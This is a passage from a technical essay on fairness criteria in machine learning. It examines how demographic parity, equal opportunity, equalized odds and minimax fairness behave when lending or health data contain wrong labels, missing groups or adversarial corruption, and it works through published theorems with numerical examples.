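Group A's risk is zero under its own correct rule, so group B is the worst-served group either way. The minimax rule refuses everyone in group B because doing so gives the lower measured risk, and ordinary training does the same. In the earlier example with missing repayers and noise, the two rules tied on worst-group risk, and only the efficiency requirement led to refusing everyone. Here the minimax rule itself selects the harmful classifier. Martinez and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming trustworthy labels.

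Demographic parity leads to the correct classifier, which approves half of each group regardless of the false labels. If the lender lowered both selection rates by one percentage point, it would add 60 recorded mistakes about group A and remove only 4 about group B. Raising both rates would add mistakes in both groups. The lender therefore approves 50% of each group. In group B it chooses the people with good credit files because, according to the records, 40% of them repay and none of the others do.

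Equal opportunity also works. The correct classifier satisfies it by approving every recorded repayer in both groups, since all 400 in group B have good credit files. If the lender refused all of group B, equal opportunity would require it to refuse all of group A as well, which would add 3,000 recorded mistakes and remove 200.

Equalized odds fails because false labels distort the false positive rate. The correct classifier approves no defaulters in group A, but in group B it approves 600 of the 1,600 people recorded as defaulters, an apparent false positive rate of 37.5%. The lender's most accurate way to match that rate is to approve 1,125 of the 3,000 defaulters in group A. It then makes no errors in group B, but its error rate in group A is about 19%. Blum and Stangl use a case like this to show that equalized odds cannot recover the correct classifier, however few labels are wrong.

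The minimax rule fails abruptly once enough of group B's repayers are mislabeled. If the records had misstated fewer than half of them, most people with good files would still have appeared to repay, and the rule would have found the correct classifier. Noise in the outcomes lowers this limit. If a third of the people on each side of the line have the less likely outcome, recorded repayers stop being a majority above the line once a quarter of repayers are mislabeled.

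Dividing each group by outcome fixed the minimax rule when repayers were missing, but it helps less here because the lender has only the recorded outcomes. The rule would approve about 73% of the people in group B with good files, and would misclassify 27% of that group's recorded repayers and 27% of its recorded defaulters. Group B's true error rate would be about 14%, which is much better than 50%.

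### When the true base rates differ

Parity succeeded because both groups had the same true base rate. Suppose instead that half of group A would repay but a smaller share of group B would, and that the records still list 60% of group B's repayers as defaulters. Under parity, the lender still selects 50% of both groups, because changing group A's rate would add more recorded mistakes than it removed. It therefore approves some people in group B who would default.

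| True base rate in B | B's error: minimax | B's error: demographic parity | B's error: equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 0% |

Parity gives group B the lower error rate when its true base rate is above 25%, half of group A's. At a base rate of 20%, the minimax rule makes fewer errors, but it refuses all 400 repayers in group B, while parity approves all of them along with 600 defaulters. Group B might still prefer parity if defaulting does little harm to borrowers.

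Equal opportunity does well in every row only because the lender can predict repayment perfectly. Suppose instead that the best rule approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and that in each group 10% of approved applicants default and 10% of rejected applicants would have repaid. It then approves 90% of the people who would repay in group A but only 79% in group B, so equal opportunity excludes it.

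### A theorem for missing examples and wrong labels together

A dataset can have both faults. Blum and Stangl's main result, Theorem 4.1, covers a process in which some members of group B go missing and some of the remaining repayers then receive the wrong label. It assumes equal base rates and unlimited data, as before. Group B's share of the population is again r and the noise is η, and three probabilities describe the bias:

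- β₊ is the probability that a positive case in group B stays in the data.
- β₋ is the probability that a negative case in group B stays in the data.
- v is the probability that a remaining positive case in group B has a negative label.

Training under equal opportunity recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2v) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2v)] > 0

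The first inequality means that refusing everyone in both groups would produce more recorded mistakes than the correct classifier. The second means that approving everyone would also produce more recorded mistakes than the correct classifier. The first can fail even if none of group B's defaulters are missing, but the second can fail only if some are.

Suppose group B is a quarter of the population and the noise is 20%. Half of group B's repayers are missing from the data, 60% of the rest have the wrong label, and no defaulters are missing. The left-hand sides are then 0.38 and 0.655, so the lender recovers the correct classifier even though only a fifth of group B's repayers remain in the data with the right label. If group B were half of the population and the noise were 40%, the first left-hand side would be −0.13, and the lender would refuse everyone.

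Equal opportunity can withstand any amount of this bias if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the noise is below one third, or if group B is at most a third of the population and the noise is below one quarter.

The proof has three steps:

1. The correct classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Repayers disappear or lose their labels at random, so the share of recorded repayers above the line does not change.
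2. Any other classifier that satisfies equal opportunity can be simplified, without adding recorded mistakes, until it is either too strict in both groups or too lenient in both.
3. As such a classifier becomes stricter or more lenient, its recorded error changes in a straight line. The lowest recorded error must therefore belong to the correct classifier, to refusing everyone or to approving everyone, and the two inequalities exclude the last two.

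Blum and Stangl also show that reweighting works when wrong labels are the only fault in the data. In the example with 8,000 applicants, matching group A's ratio of repayers to defaulters requires giving the 400 recorded repayers in group B a weight of 4, so they count as 1,600. Among people with good files, they now outweigh the 600 recorded defaulters, so ordinary training produces a model that approves that group.

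Reweighting can fail when both faults are present, because their effects on the ratio of repayers to defaulters can cancel out. Suppose group B has 300 repayers and 900 defaulters, the same ratio as group A. If 600 defaulters are missing from the data and half of the repayers are mislabeled, the data contain 150 people labeled as repayers and 450 labeled as defaulters. The ratio is still one to three, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people above the line now appear to default, and any further bias would lead ordinary training to refuse everyone in group B. Equal opportunity still recovers the correct classifier if group A is large enough.

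### Extending the theorem

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, Sharma and Deshpande prove the result in a different way that extends to other cases. They start from how the bias changes the repayment rate for each credit file. If p is the true rate in group B, then

recorded rate = (1 − v)p / [p + c(1 − p)], where c = β₋/β₊

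Within group B, a file with a higher true rate always has a higher recorded rate, so the bias doesn't change the ranking of files, and the lender can go wrong only by setting the threshold in the wrong place. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody's true chance of repaying lies between η and 1 − η, so every threshold in that range produces the same decisions. Recovery requires only that the biased data put both groups' thresholds in that range.

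This approach shows that the two inequalities are both necessary and sufficient when the noise is the same for everyone, and still sufficient when it varies between people up to a limit of η. Sharma and Deshpande assume equal base rates in this version and state that the correct classifier satisfies equal opportunity, but equal base rates do not guarantee this, so the result needs equal true positive rates as a separate assumption. For example, if outcomes in group A were perfectly predictable and 20% of the people on each side of group B's line had the less likely outcome, both base rates could be 50%, but the true positive rates would be 100% for group A and 80% for group B.

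They also consider populations with no gap by letting the lender decline to decide about people whose chance of repaying lies between η and 1 − η. The theorem states that a model trained under equal opportunity will make the same decisions as this lender about everyone else. But its proof assumes that nobody is in the undecided range, so it does not establish the result for populations with no gap.

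Theorem 10 applies even when the lender can use only certain types of model, such as linear rules, provided that the best available classifier satisfies equal opportunity and would remain the best after small changes to the repayment rates. When wrong labels are the only fault, the theorem's conditions reduce to ε ≥ r × v, where ε is the size of change that the classifier can withstand. In the example with 8,000 applicants, ε would have to be at least 0.15. A lender would struggle to check this, because ε depends on the true repayment rates.

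Bias can also accumulate if each round of decisions supplies the labels for the next. If wrong labels are the only bias, several rounds have the same effect as a single round with a higher error rate. For example, if each round made 20% of the remaining correct labels for group B's repayers negative, 59% would be wrong after four rounds, close to the 60% in the example.

### Why two papers disagree about parity

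Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity cannot recover the correct classifier under either kind of bias. Sharma and Deshpande's Theorem 7 gives conditions under which it can:

β₊(1 − η)[1 − 2η − 2r(v − η)] + β₋η[1 − 2η − 2r(1 − η)] > 0

β₊η[1 − 2r(1 − v) − 2η(1 − r)] + β₋(1 − η)[1 − 2η(1 − r)] > 0

The first inequality means that lowering both groups' selection rates together would add recorded mistakes, and the second means that raising them together would too. According to the theorem, these conditions are necessary and sufficient.

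For wrong labels alone, Sharma and Deshpande are right. Blum and Stangl's only worked example against parity involves missing repayers. They write that parity has "similar limitations" under label bias but give no example. There cannot be one in which wrong labels make the correct classifier violate parity, because changing a label does not change anyone's features, group or decision. When nobody is missing, the conditions for parity and for equal opportunity both simplify to

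2rv(1 − η) < 1 − 2η

In the example with 8,000 applicants, the left-hand side is 0.3 and the right-hand side is 1, so both criteria succeed.

When people are missing, the two papers measure selection rates on different sets of people. Blum and Stangl calculate them from the people who remain, so parity excluded the correct classifier in the earlier example, where there was no noise and half of group B's repayers were missing. Theorem 7 implies that parity recovers it in the same example. The theorem's proof calculates selection rates and weighs mistakes as if every credit file were still as common as before anyone went missing, so the correct classifier selects half of each group.

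Theorem 7 therefore describes a lender that has the application forms of everyone who applied but a biased set of repayment records. This is realistic, since lenders often keep the forms of people they refuse. In the earlier example with noise of 1/3 and two thirds of group B's repayers missing, imposing parity on the remaining records alone gave group B a true error rate of 36%. If the lender instead measured selection rates and weighed mistakes over all the application forms, it would recover the correct classifier, and group B's error rate would fall to 33%, the lowest possible.

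A lender that has only the remaining records should follow Blum and Stangl's result. Parity can still work if group B's repayers and defaulters go missing at the same rate, because the mix of credit files then stays the same.

### Which kind of bias parity can correct

Favier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by assuming that both groups have the same base rate in a fair world, and asking whether minimising the parity gap in the biased data recovers that world. It can under label bias, because the data still contain the right mix of people, so the parity gap is the same in the data as in the fair world. This generally fails under selection bias, their term for data that omit some kinds of people more than others. They prove that if the omissions reduce the share of positive cases in one group but not the other, the fair model itself has a parity gap in the biased data. A lender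 that closes this gap therefore moves away from the fair model.

They use this result to explain an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, who added increasing amounts of each bias to artificial data. Penalising the parity gap worked under label bias but overshot under selection bias. One version measured the gap on a separate, unbiased set of people without labels, and its performance stayed steady as the selection bias grew. The lender in Theorem 7 can similarly measure selection rates on all its applicants.

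Favier and colleagues averaged their simulation results over 10 repetitions. A method that reduces the parity gap during training was the most accurate under label bias but overcorrected under selection bias. A form of reweighting that makes the label independent of the group did worse under selection bias than they expected, since its formula reverses the selection process. They suggest that the random forests they trained may not respond strongly to weights.

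It can be hard to tell which bias is present, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration's system wrongly flagged thousands of parents for fraud and disproportionately affected people who were not Dutch. Its training data relied heavily on tips from the public. Favier and colleagues consider it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily for the same conduct, so they treat the case as selection bias. But if officials recorded some innocent people as fraudsters because of such tips, the data also had wrong labels.

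### How far the criteria drift

Most populations have no gap around the threshold. Suppose that chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0% to 100% in both groups, and that group B is a quarter of the population. The correct rule approves everyone with a chance above 50% and has an error rate of 25% in both groups. If the records list 60% of group B's repayers as defaulters, nobody in that group has a recorded chance above 40%, so ordinary training and the minimax Pareto rule both refuse the whole group. Under demographic parity or equal opportunity, the lender instead raises the threshold on the true chance of repaying to about 59% in both groups, which selects 41% of each group rather than 50%. Neither criterion recovers the correct classifier exactly, but the error rate rises only from 25.0% to 25.8% in each group.

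Liao and Naghizadeh (2023), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, model a firm that sets a score threshold for each group. They ask whether a rule that satisfies a fairness criterion on biased data also satisfies it in the true population. If the data understate the qualifications of group B by a constant proportion, demographic parity and equal opportunity still hold, but equal false positive rates do not. Under all three criteria, the thresholds rise in both groups as the bias grows.

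The explanation is that each criterion depends on particular facts about the population, and fails if the bias distorts them. Equal opportunity depends on the scores of people who would repay. Mislabelling some of them at random leaves the others with the same distribution of scores, but it adds repayers to the recorded defaulters and so distorts the false positive rate. The results for four kinds of error are:

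| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's repayers recorded as defaulters | holds | holds | fails |
| A's defaulters recorded as repayers | holds | fails | holds |
| Scores of B's repayers too low | fails | fails | holds |
| Scores of B's defaulters too low | fails | holds | fails |

Equalized odds requires both of the last two criteria, so it generally fails in every row. Demographic parity still holds under either kind of wrong label, but it fails under either kind of wrong score because wrong scores change who is above the threshold.

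A firm can satisfy a fairness criterion while its decisions get worse, as when the lender in the example selected too few people from both groups. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that if few people in group B are qualified, a small amount of label bias moves that group's threshold further under parity than under equal opportunity. In their credit score experiment, the firm accordingly lost more under parity.

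That experiment used FICO scores for Black and white Americans and the share of people at each score who repaid. Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers by up to half. Even a fairly small reduction would have led a lender with no fairness constraint to refuse every Black applicant. All the fairness criteria they tested prevented this. Under the criterion meant to equalise false positive rates, the gap between the two groups' rates grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4.

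The experiments used the Adult and German credit data, with up to half of the labels changed for qualified people in the disadvantaged group and, separately, for unqualified people in the advantaged group. The results mostly matched the first two rows of the table, except that equal opportunity still held on the German data when the advantaged group's labels were changed. Few people in that group were unqualified, and true positive rates were already high. Some constrained classifiers were also more accurate on clean test data than the unconstrained one.

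A simulation in which scores were too low for group B's qualified members gave a different ranking of the criteria. False positive rates stayed equal, but parity and equal opportunity failed, and equal opportunity was more sensitive to the error than parity. A lender therefore needs to know whether its labels or its scores are wrong before choosing between these criteria.

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* acknowledges in its appendix that its experiments treat existing datasets as correct before adding errors. If the original labels were already biased, the experiments measured only the effect of the added bias.

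### Health costs in place of health needs

The American health care algorithm mentioned earlier helped health systems choose patients for extra help with complex conditions, using the cost of care to represent need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, and traced the difference to unequal access to care. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

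The developers built the algorithm to predict costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. An auditor comparing the two groups' prediction errors would therefore have found nothing wrong. Minimax training on costs would not have helped either, because predicting Black patients' costs more accurately would have reproduced the lower spending on them more closely.

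Demographic parity might not have produced the right result. It would have given Black patients 46.5% of the places only if they were 46.5% of the patients considered, which is much more than their share of the American population. If Black patients were more likely to need help, equal selection rates would have left some of that need unmet. The table of base rates above shows the same situation, except that here the disadvantaged group has the higher base rate.

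Choosing a better label addressed the cause of the disparity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. It also cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Obermeyer and colleagues considered the approach typical of the industry, but the disparity could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

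The case also differs from the theorems about wrong labels, which assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome. Lower spending probably did not affect every Black patient equally, since someone with good insurance or a nearby hospital might have received as much care as a white patient.

### Finding and correcting wrong labels

The 2025 study of racial biases in health care data tested its tool, AEquity, on this case. AEquity compares how readily a model learns each possible label in each group. The researchers used it to compare total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as labels, in a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of the available data) with equal numbers of Black and white patients. The study concludes that AEquity can identify the least biased label from a small sample. A health system can use it this way only if it has already recorded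 a better label than cost.

Favier and colleagues offer a check for a lender that has only one set of labels. Suppose errors depend only on group and outcome, the two groups have the same true base rate, and label errors are more likely to leave an outcome unchanged than to reverse it. Each group's true base rate must then lie between two limits:

lower limit = 1 − (share of the group recorded as defaulting) / (highest recorded default rate for any credit file)

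upper limit = (share of the group recorded as repaying) / (highest recorded repayment rate for any credit file)

In the example with 8,000 applicants, 20% of group B appear to repay. The highest recorded repayment rate for any of the group's files is 40%, and the highest default rate is 100%, so group B's true base rate must be between 20% and 50%. Group A's true base rate must be exactly 50%, so the two groups could have the same base rate. If everyone in group B with a particular file were recorded as repaying, the upper limit for group B would be 20%, and label bias of this kind could not explain the difference between the groups.

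Passing the check does not prove that the labels are wrong, because the records would look the same if only 40% of the people in group B with good files actually repaid. The lender also has to estimate the repayment rate for each file, which is difficult when few people have that file.

Other recent methods look for individual labels that may be wrong. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's mistakes, without retraining the model. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) averages these estimates over all misclassified test cases and flags the training examples with extreme values. In the lending example, the classifier's mistakes would include refusing people in group B who are correctly recorded as having repaid. The method would probably flag people with similar files who are recorded as having defaulted. Some of them could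 really have defaulted, for reasons the files don't show, so the lender would still have to investigate.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deals with labels that are outlines drawn on images. An annotator might consistently draw the outline of an organ too small for one group of patients. The method estimates how often each recorded label stands for each true label, then checks whether the errors run in one direction for a particular group. It does not require knowing in advance what form the bias takes.

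*GFLC* (2025) proposes a graph-based method for correcting labels when errors also depend on a person's features. Every criterion discussed here can fail when labels contain such errors. Suppose the 600 mislabelled repayers in group B all live in one district, where the records list every repayer as a defaulter. The lender can then satisfy equal opportunity by approving only the other 400 repayers, because they are the only ones recorded as repaying. The minimax rule also approves only those 400, and group B's true error rate is 30% under both.

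Parity is worse in this case. It makes the lender approve 600 more people from group B, but the records don't distinguish the 600 mislabelled repayers from the 1,000 defaulters. If the lender chose among them at random, it would approve about 225 repayers and 375 defaulters, and group B's true error rate would be 37.5%. Parity can correct the number of people selected from a group, but the lender needs some accurate labels to identify the repayers.

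Collecting more records from group B does not help if the new records have the same errors. Ceccon and colleagues changed the labels of positive cases in the disadvantaged group and found a large effect on that group's true positive rate. When they changed 20% of these labels, the gap in true positive rates was smaller if the training data excluded the group than if it included all its members. A model trained only on group A can serve group B well if credit files predict repayment in the same way in both groups. Otherwise, the lender needs accurate labels for at least some of group B.

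## What can be learned from arbitrarily corrupted data

The recovery theorems in the last two sections assume that the data are wrong in a known pattern, such as repayers going missing at random. Konstantinov and Lampert drop that assumption and let the all-knowing adversary described earlier corrupt a fraction α of the records, chosen at random. They proved that for some problems, no training method can guarantee getting close to the best available combination of accuracy and demographic parity, or of accuracy and equal opportunity, however many records the lender has.

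### Two populations that produce the same records

The proof describes two populations that require different classifiers but look identical after the adversary corrupts the data. Kearns and Li had earlier used the same technique for accuracy alone.

Suppose a lender has 10,200 records, of which the adversary fabricated 200, just under 2%. The other 10,000 are genuine, and 1,000 of them come from group B. There are only four kinds of credit file:

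| Credit file | Genuine records, population 1 | Genuine records, population 2 | What the lender sees in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,900 in A, all repay | the same | 8,900 in A, all repay |
| 2 | 900 in B, all default | the same | 900 in B, all default |
| 3 | 100 in B, all repay | 100 in A, all default | 100 repayers in B, 100 defaulters in A |
| 4 | 100 in A, all default | 100 in B, all repay | 100 repayers in B, 100 defaulters in A |

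In population 1, the adversary invents 100 defaulters in group A with file 3 and 100 repayers in group B with file 4. In population 2, it swaps the two files.

The lender must choose between two classifiers. Both approve file 1 and refuse file 2, but one also approves file 3 and the other file 4. In population 1, the first makes no mistakes, while the second makes 200 and has a gap in selection rates of 100 points instead of 89. In population 2, these results are reversed. Nothing in the records favours either classifier, so every training method picks the wrong one at least half the time in at least one of the populations. More records would not help, because their proportions would stay the same.

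Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 1 generalises this example. If r is group B's share of the population, and is at most one half, then with probability at least one half

excess error ≥ the smaller of α/(1 − α) and 2r(1 − r)

excess parity gap ≥ the smaller of α/[2r(1 − r)(1 − α)] and 1

The excess error and excess parity gap are measured against a better classifier that the lender could have chosen. With 2% of the records corrupted, the excess error is about 2 points, as Kearns and Li's work already implied. The excess parity gap depends much more on the size of the smaller group. It is 4 points if the groups are equally large, 11 points if group B is 10% of the population, and 52 points if group B is 2%.

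A second theorem gives a similar result for equal opportunity, but here the excess gap in true positive rates depends on the share of the population who belong to group B and would repay. If group B is 10% of the population and half its members would repay, that share is 5% and the excess gap is 20 percentage points.

These are worst-case results. Some population and some adversary defeat every training method, but they may differ from one method to another, and a particular lender may face neither. The results also depend on which classifiers are available. If the lender may approve everyone, it can satisfy both criteria whatever the adversary does, although its accuracy may be terrible. The example also assumes that the classifiers see the credit file but not the group. A lender that could use the group would approve everyone in group B with file 3 or 4 and refuse everyone in group A with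 those files, making no mistakes in either population.

### Optimal accuracy with a large parity gap

Konstantinov and Lampert were more worried about classifiers that are as accurate as any available but needlessly unfair than about inaccurate ones, which are often easy to spot. Their Theorem 3 shows that an adversary can also force a classifier to be unfair in this way, with an excess parity gap of at least α/(2r), up to a maximum of 1. With 2% corruption and a group that makes up 10% of the population, the excess gap is at least 10 percentage points.

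A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose that only half of the people with file 3 and half of those with file 4 repay, whichever group they belong to. Both classifiers then make 100 mistakes in either population. One still has a parity gap 11 points wider than the other, but the lender can't tell which, because the fabricated records hide which group has which file. Monitoring group risks wouldn't help either, because each group's error rate is the same under both classifiers. The classifiers differ in the type of mistake they make, since one wrongly approves 50 people in group B and the other wrongly refuses 50.

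Konstantinov and Lampert point out that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time if the lender does not record applicants' groups when it makes decisions.

### What a lender can still guarantee

The damage has an upper limit as well. Konstantinov and Lampert studied a lender that chooses the classifier with the lowest value of

measured error + λ × measured parity gap

where λ is the importance it gives to parity. With enough data, the true value of this sum is very likely to be within

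3α + 2λ × 2α/(r/3 + α)

of the lowest value available. For small amounts of corruption, the first term grows in proportion to α and the second in proportion to α/r, as in the lower bounds. No other method could improve on this by more than a constant factor.

However, the constant is large. With λ = 1, 0.1% corruption and a 10% group, the guarantee is 12 points, while Theorem 1 shows only that the damage is at least 0.7 points for some populations. At 2% corruption, the guarantee exceeds 150 points, making it practically useless. The theorems therefore describe how the damage grows with corruption and shrinks with group size much better than they predict its amount.

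A second method doesn't need λ. It lists the classifiers whose measured error is close to the lowest and those whose measured gap is close to the smallest, then picks any classifier on both lists. It works if one classifier is the best for both accuracy and parity, but the lender has to know α and r to decide what counts as close. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating these two values by having a trusted authority check a small random sample of the records.

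### Randomised classifiers

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) gave a more optimistic answer in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* by letting the lender randomise. For each group, the lender may ignore its classifier with some probability p and instead approve the applicant with probability q. The lender may also treat the groups differently.

They count a method as successful if its classifier satisfies the fairness criterion exactly on the corrupted data and is nearly as accurate, on the true population, as the best classifier that satisfies the criterion there. They assume that such a classifier exists and set aside questions of sample size. The accuracy lost is then:

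- at most proportional to α under demographic parity, which is the best possible rate even without a fairness constraint
- at most proportional to √α under equal opportunity, and no method can improve on this rate
- in the worst case, a constant that does not shrink with α under equalized odds

An example shows where the differences come from. Suppose the lender has 10,000 records, 200 of them fabricated, and group B is 10% of the population. Half of each group would repay, and the files separate repayers from defaulters perfectly, so the correct classifier satisfies all three criteria. About 980 genuine records come from group B, 490 of them repayers. The adversary puts all 200 fabricated records in group B, and chooses them to do damage under whichever criterion the lender enforces:

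| Criterion | Fabricated records | True error in A | True error in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 200 repayers with good files | 0% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 200 repayers with bad files | 0% | 50% | 5% |
| Equalized odds | 100 repayers with bad files, 100 defaulters with good files | 17% | 0% | 15% |

The correct classifier now appears to violate demographic parity, because it seems to select 690 of the 1,180 people in group B, or 58%, but only 50% of group A. Without randomising, the lender could equalise the rates only by approving or refusing everyone, which would make half of its decisions wrong. It can instead equalise them by randomly refusing one in seven of the people in group B whom it would otherwise approve. In general, Blum and colleagues' construction changes at most 2α/(1 − α) of all decisions, or about 4% when α is 2%.

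Equal opportunity is harder to repair. The correct classifier refuses the 200 invented repayers, so its measured true positive rate in group B is only 71%. The lender can't pick out the invented repayers, a task Blum and colleagues compare to finding a needle in a haystack, so to raise the rate to 100% it has to approve everyone with a bad file, including all of group B's genuine defaulters. The alternative is to refuse 29% of the repayers in group A to match group B's rate, which would be a mistake for 13% of all applicants instead of 5%.

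This choice also explains the square root. Giving up on group B adds at most r, its share of the population, to the loss, while lowering the true positive rate in group A adds roughly α/r. The adversary increases the loss most when these two amounts are similar, which happens when r is close to √α. If group B's share is fixed and α keeps falling, the loss eventually falls in proportion to α here too.

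Under equalized odds, corrupting the smaller group's data also worsens decisions about the larger group. In the corrupted data, no rule can separate group B's repayers from its defaulters better than with a true positive rate of 83% and a false positive rate of 17%, so the lender has to make equally poor decisions about group A. If group B's share is no larger than α, the adversary can add a copy of every record in the group with the opposite repayment outcome. The group's records then contain no information about who will repay, and the lender has to decide at random about both groups.

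Blum and colleagues measure fairness on the corrupted data, while Konstantinov and Lampert measure it in the true population, so these results do not refute the earlier paper. In the parity example, the lender's own records show no gap, but in the true population the lender approves 50% of group A and 43% of group B. Blum and colleagues count this as a success because accuracy has hardly changed, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert would count the 7-point gap against the lender. Blum and colleagues also describe the earlier paper as proving a constant loss of accuracy. In Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 1, however, the loss of accuracy is never more than α/(1 − α), while the parity gap can become very large.

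Randomising helps even without a fairness constraint. If the lender in the first example tossed a coin to choose between its two classifiers, it would make 100 mistakes on average in either population, instead of none in one and 200 in the other. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that this halving is possible whenever a perfect classifier exists. A randomised classifier can then reduce the error to about half of α/(1 − α) with a realistic amount of data, and no method can do better in the worst case.

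### Whether minimax fairness escapes

The minimax rule doesn't compare selection rates or true positive rates, but it does need each group's risk, which the adversary can also distort. If the adversary puts all of its records in one group, the fabricated share of that group's data is

α / [(1 − α)r + α]

If 2% of the data are corrupted and group B makes up 10% of the population, fabricated records can make up 0.02/0.118, or about 17%, of group B's data. In a sample of 10,000, group B would have 980 genuine records and 200 fabricated ones. If a classifier's true error rate on group B is 20%, its measured error rate could be anywhere from 16.6%, if it is right about all the fabricated records, to 33.6%, if it is wrong about all of them. If its error rate on group A were 18%, the adversary could make either group appear worse served.

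A wrong measurement doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. In the example with good and bad files, a minimax lender that could treat the groups separately would keep the correct rule, because the 490 genuine people with each type of file outnumber the fabricated ones. But if 199 of the genuine people in group B had an unusual type of file and all repaid, the adversary could invent 200 defaulters with the same type of file. The lender would then refuse everyone who has it, wrongly rejecting 20% of group B.

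Ordinary training would make the same mistake. Its overall error would rise by only 2 points, which is why accuracy seems robust to corruption, but the increase would fall entirely on one small group. Randomising could halve that increase. If the lender treated group B as a separate learning problem with 17% corruption, Blanc's formula would give an error of about 10%.

Blum and colleagues discuss minimax fairness briefly and informally in an appendix. They conclude that it "seems incompatible with malicious noise", because an adversary can always cause a high error rate in a group whose share is about as small as α. They list it with equalized odds among the criteria that can lose a constant amount of accuracy, but the two criteria have different consequences for group A. When group B's files contain no information, its measured risk is 50% whatever the lender does. If the lender can treat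 the groups separately, the minimax Pareto rule still requires it to serve group A as well as possible, so only group B suffers. If one rule has to serve both groups, or the lender has set a ceiling on group risks below 50%, group A may suffer too, or there may be no acceptable classifier.

Dividing groups by outcome protected the minimax rule when repayers went missing at random, but it makes the rule more fragile under arbitrary corruption because smaller groups are easier to corrupt. If half of group B would repay, the adversary could fabricate 29% of that group's recorded repayers. The smallest group in the hospital data, younger nonwhite patients who died, made up 0.4% of the records. With 2% corruption, 84% of that group's records could be false.

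When nobody has recorded the groups, some methods look for underserved people among the training examples that a model gets wrong, and give those examples more weight. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on images after corrupting 1% or 2% of the training set. On Waterbirds, one method flagged about 95% of the rarest genuine group and at least 98% of the corrupted images, so it gave both more weight. A tool for removing corrupted images also removed genuine images from the rare groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41% with this tool and 55% when the researchers prevented it from removing those genuine images. They also proved, under fairly strong assumptions, that one can't use high loss to distinguish mislabelled examples from a genuine minority.

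### Whether impossibility makes parity the wrong target

One might conclude from these theorems that lenders should stop aiming for demographic parity or equal opportunity. The argument needs four premises:

1. A lender can't rule out arbitrary corruption of its data.
2. Under arbitrary corruption, no method can guarantee a result close to the best combination of accuracy and group fairness.
3. A lender should pursue only targets that it can be sure of approaching.
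4. Another target, such as minimax fairness, passes this test.

Konstantinov and Lampert prove the second premise for the worst case, but they do not draw the conclusion. They do not address the choice of fairness measure, and instead recommend stricter data collection and the study of more limited kinds of corruption.

The first premise is often too pessimistic. A lender may know that only some fields are unreliable, or be able to compare several datasets. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) studies an adversary that can change group membership but not files or outcomes, and assumes a minimum group size. If that minimum is 10%, its bound guarantees about 92% of the intended level of fairness when 0.1% of the records are corrupted, but guarantees nothing when 2% are. *FLEA* (2021) considers fair learning when unreliable data come from several sources.

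The third premise would exclude too much, because Kearns and Li's result means that no method can guarantee the best available accuracy either, and nobody infers from this that accuracy is the wrong target. Corrupting 2% of the data lowers overall accuracy by 2 points but worsens parity by 11, and a defender of the argument could cite that difference. But overall accuracy is an average over everyone, while the parity gap depends on a small group. Within group B alone, accuracy can fall by 20 points. This also defeats the fourth premise, because a minimax lender needs to know the small group's error rate.

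The bound for clean data proved that demographic parity conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ. The failure in Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem has a different source. In each population of their construction, the more accurate of the two classifiers also has the smaller parity gap, so the lender fails even though the two goals agree. In Blum and colleagues' examples, the correct classifier is likewise perfectly accurate and perfectly fair, and the accuracy loss comes from enforcing a criterion on false records.

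Another claim is that a lender can't verify from its data that a classifier meets the target. The theorems strongly support this for demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the 17% calculation extends it to group risks. A fairness certificate based only on an untrusted dataset may therefore mean little for a small group.

No theorem about learning could establish the last claim, that equal selection rates are not a worthwhile target. Whether they matter depends on what the decisions do to people and on why the groups differ, and the corrupted records change neither. Blum and colleagues mention an argument that the loss from enforcing a constraint can even be useful, because a constraint that holds both groups to a lower standard gives an organisation a reason to improve its data. Equalized odds would give the lender in the example above such a reason, because bad records about group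 B would make its decisions about group A worse. Under the minimax Pareto rule, a lender that could treat the groups separately would lose much less.

The theorems help a lender choose a training constraint when it has only untrusted data. Enforcing equalized odds for a very small group is risky, while demographic parity reduces overall accuracy much less if the lender can randomise. A small trusted dataset would help more than any choice of constraint. If the lender verified the group membership and application file of 400 randomly chosen applicants from group B, it could estimate that group's selection rate to within about 5 percentage points, however corrupt the training data were. Estimating the group's error rate would be harder, because the lender would also need true outcomes for people it would otherwise refuse.

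## Whether to equalise decisions or reduce the worst errors

Demographic parity makes more sense for decisions that give people a benefit, such as a loan or a job, than for diagnoses, which help patients only if they are correct. Demographic parity concerns who receives a benefit, while minimax fairness concerns how well a system serves each group.

### Loans, jobs and diagnoses

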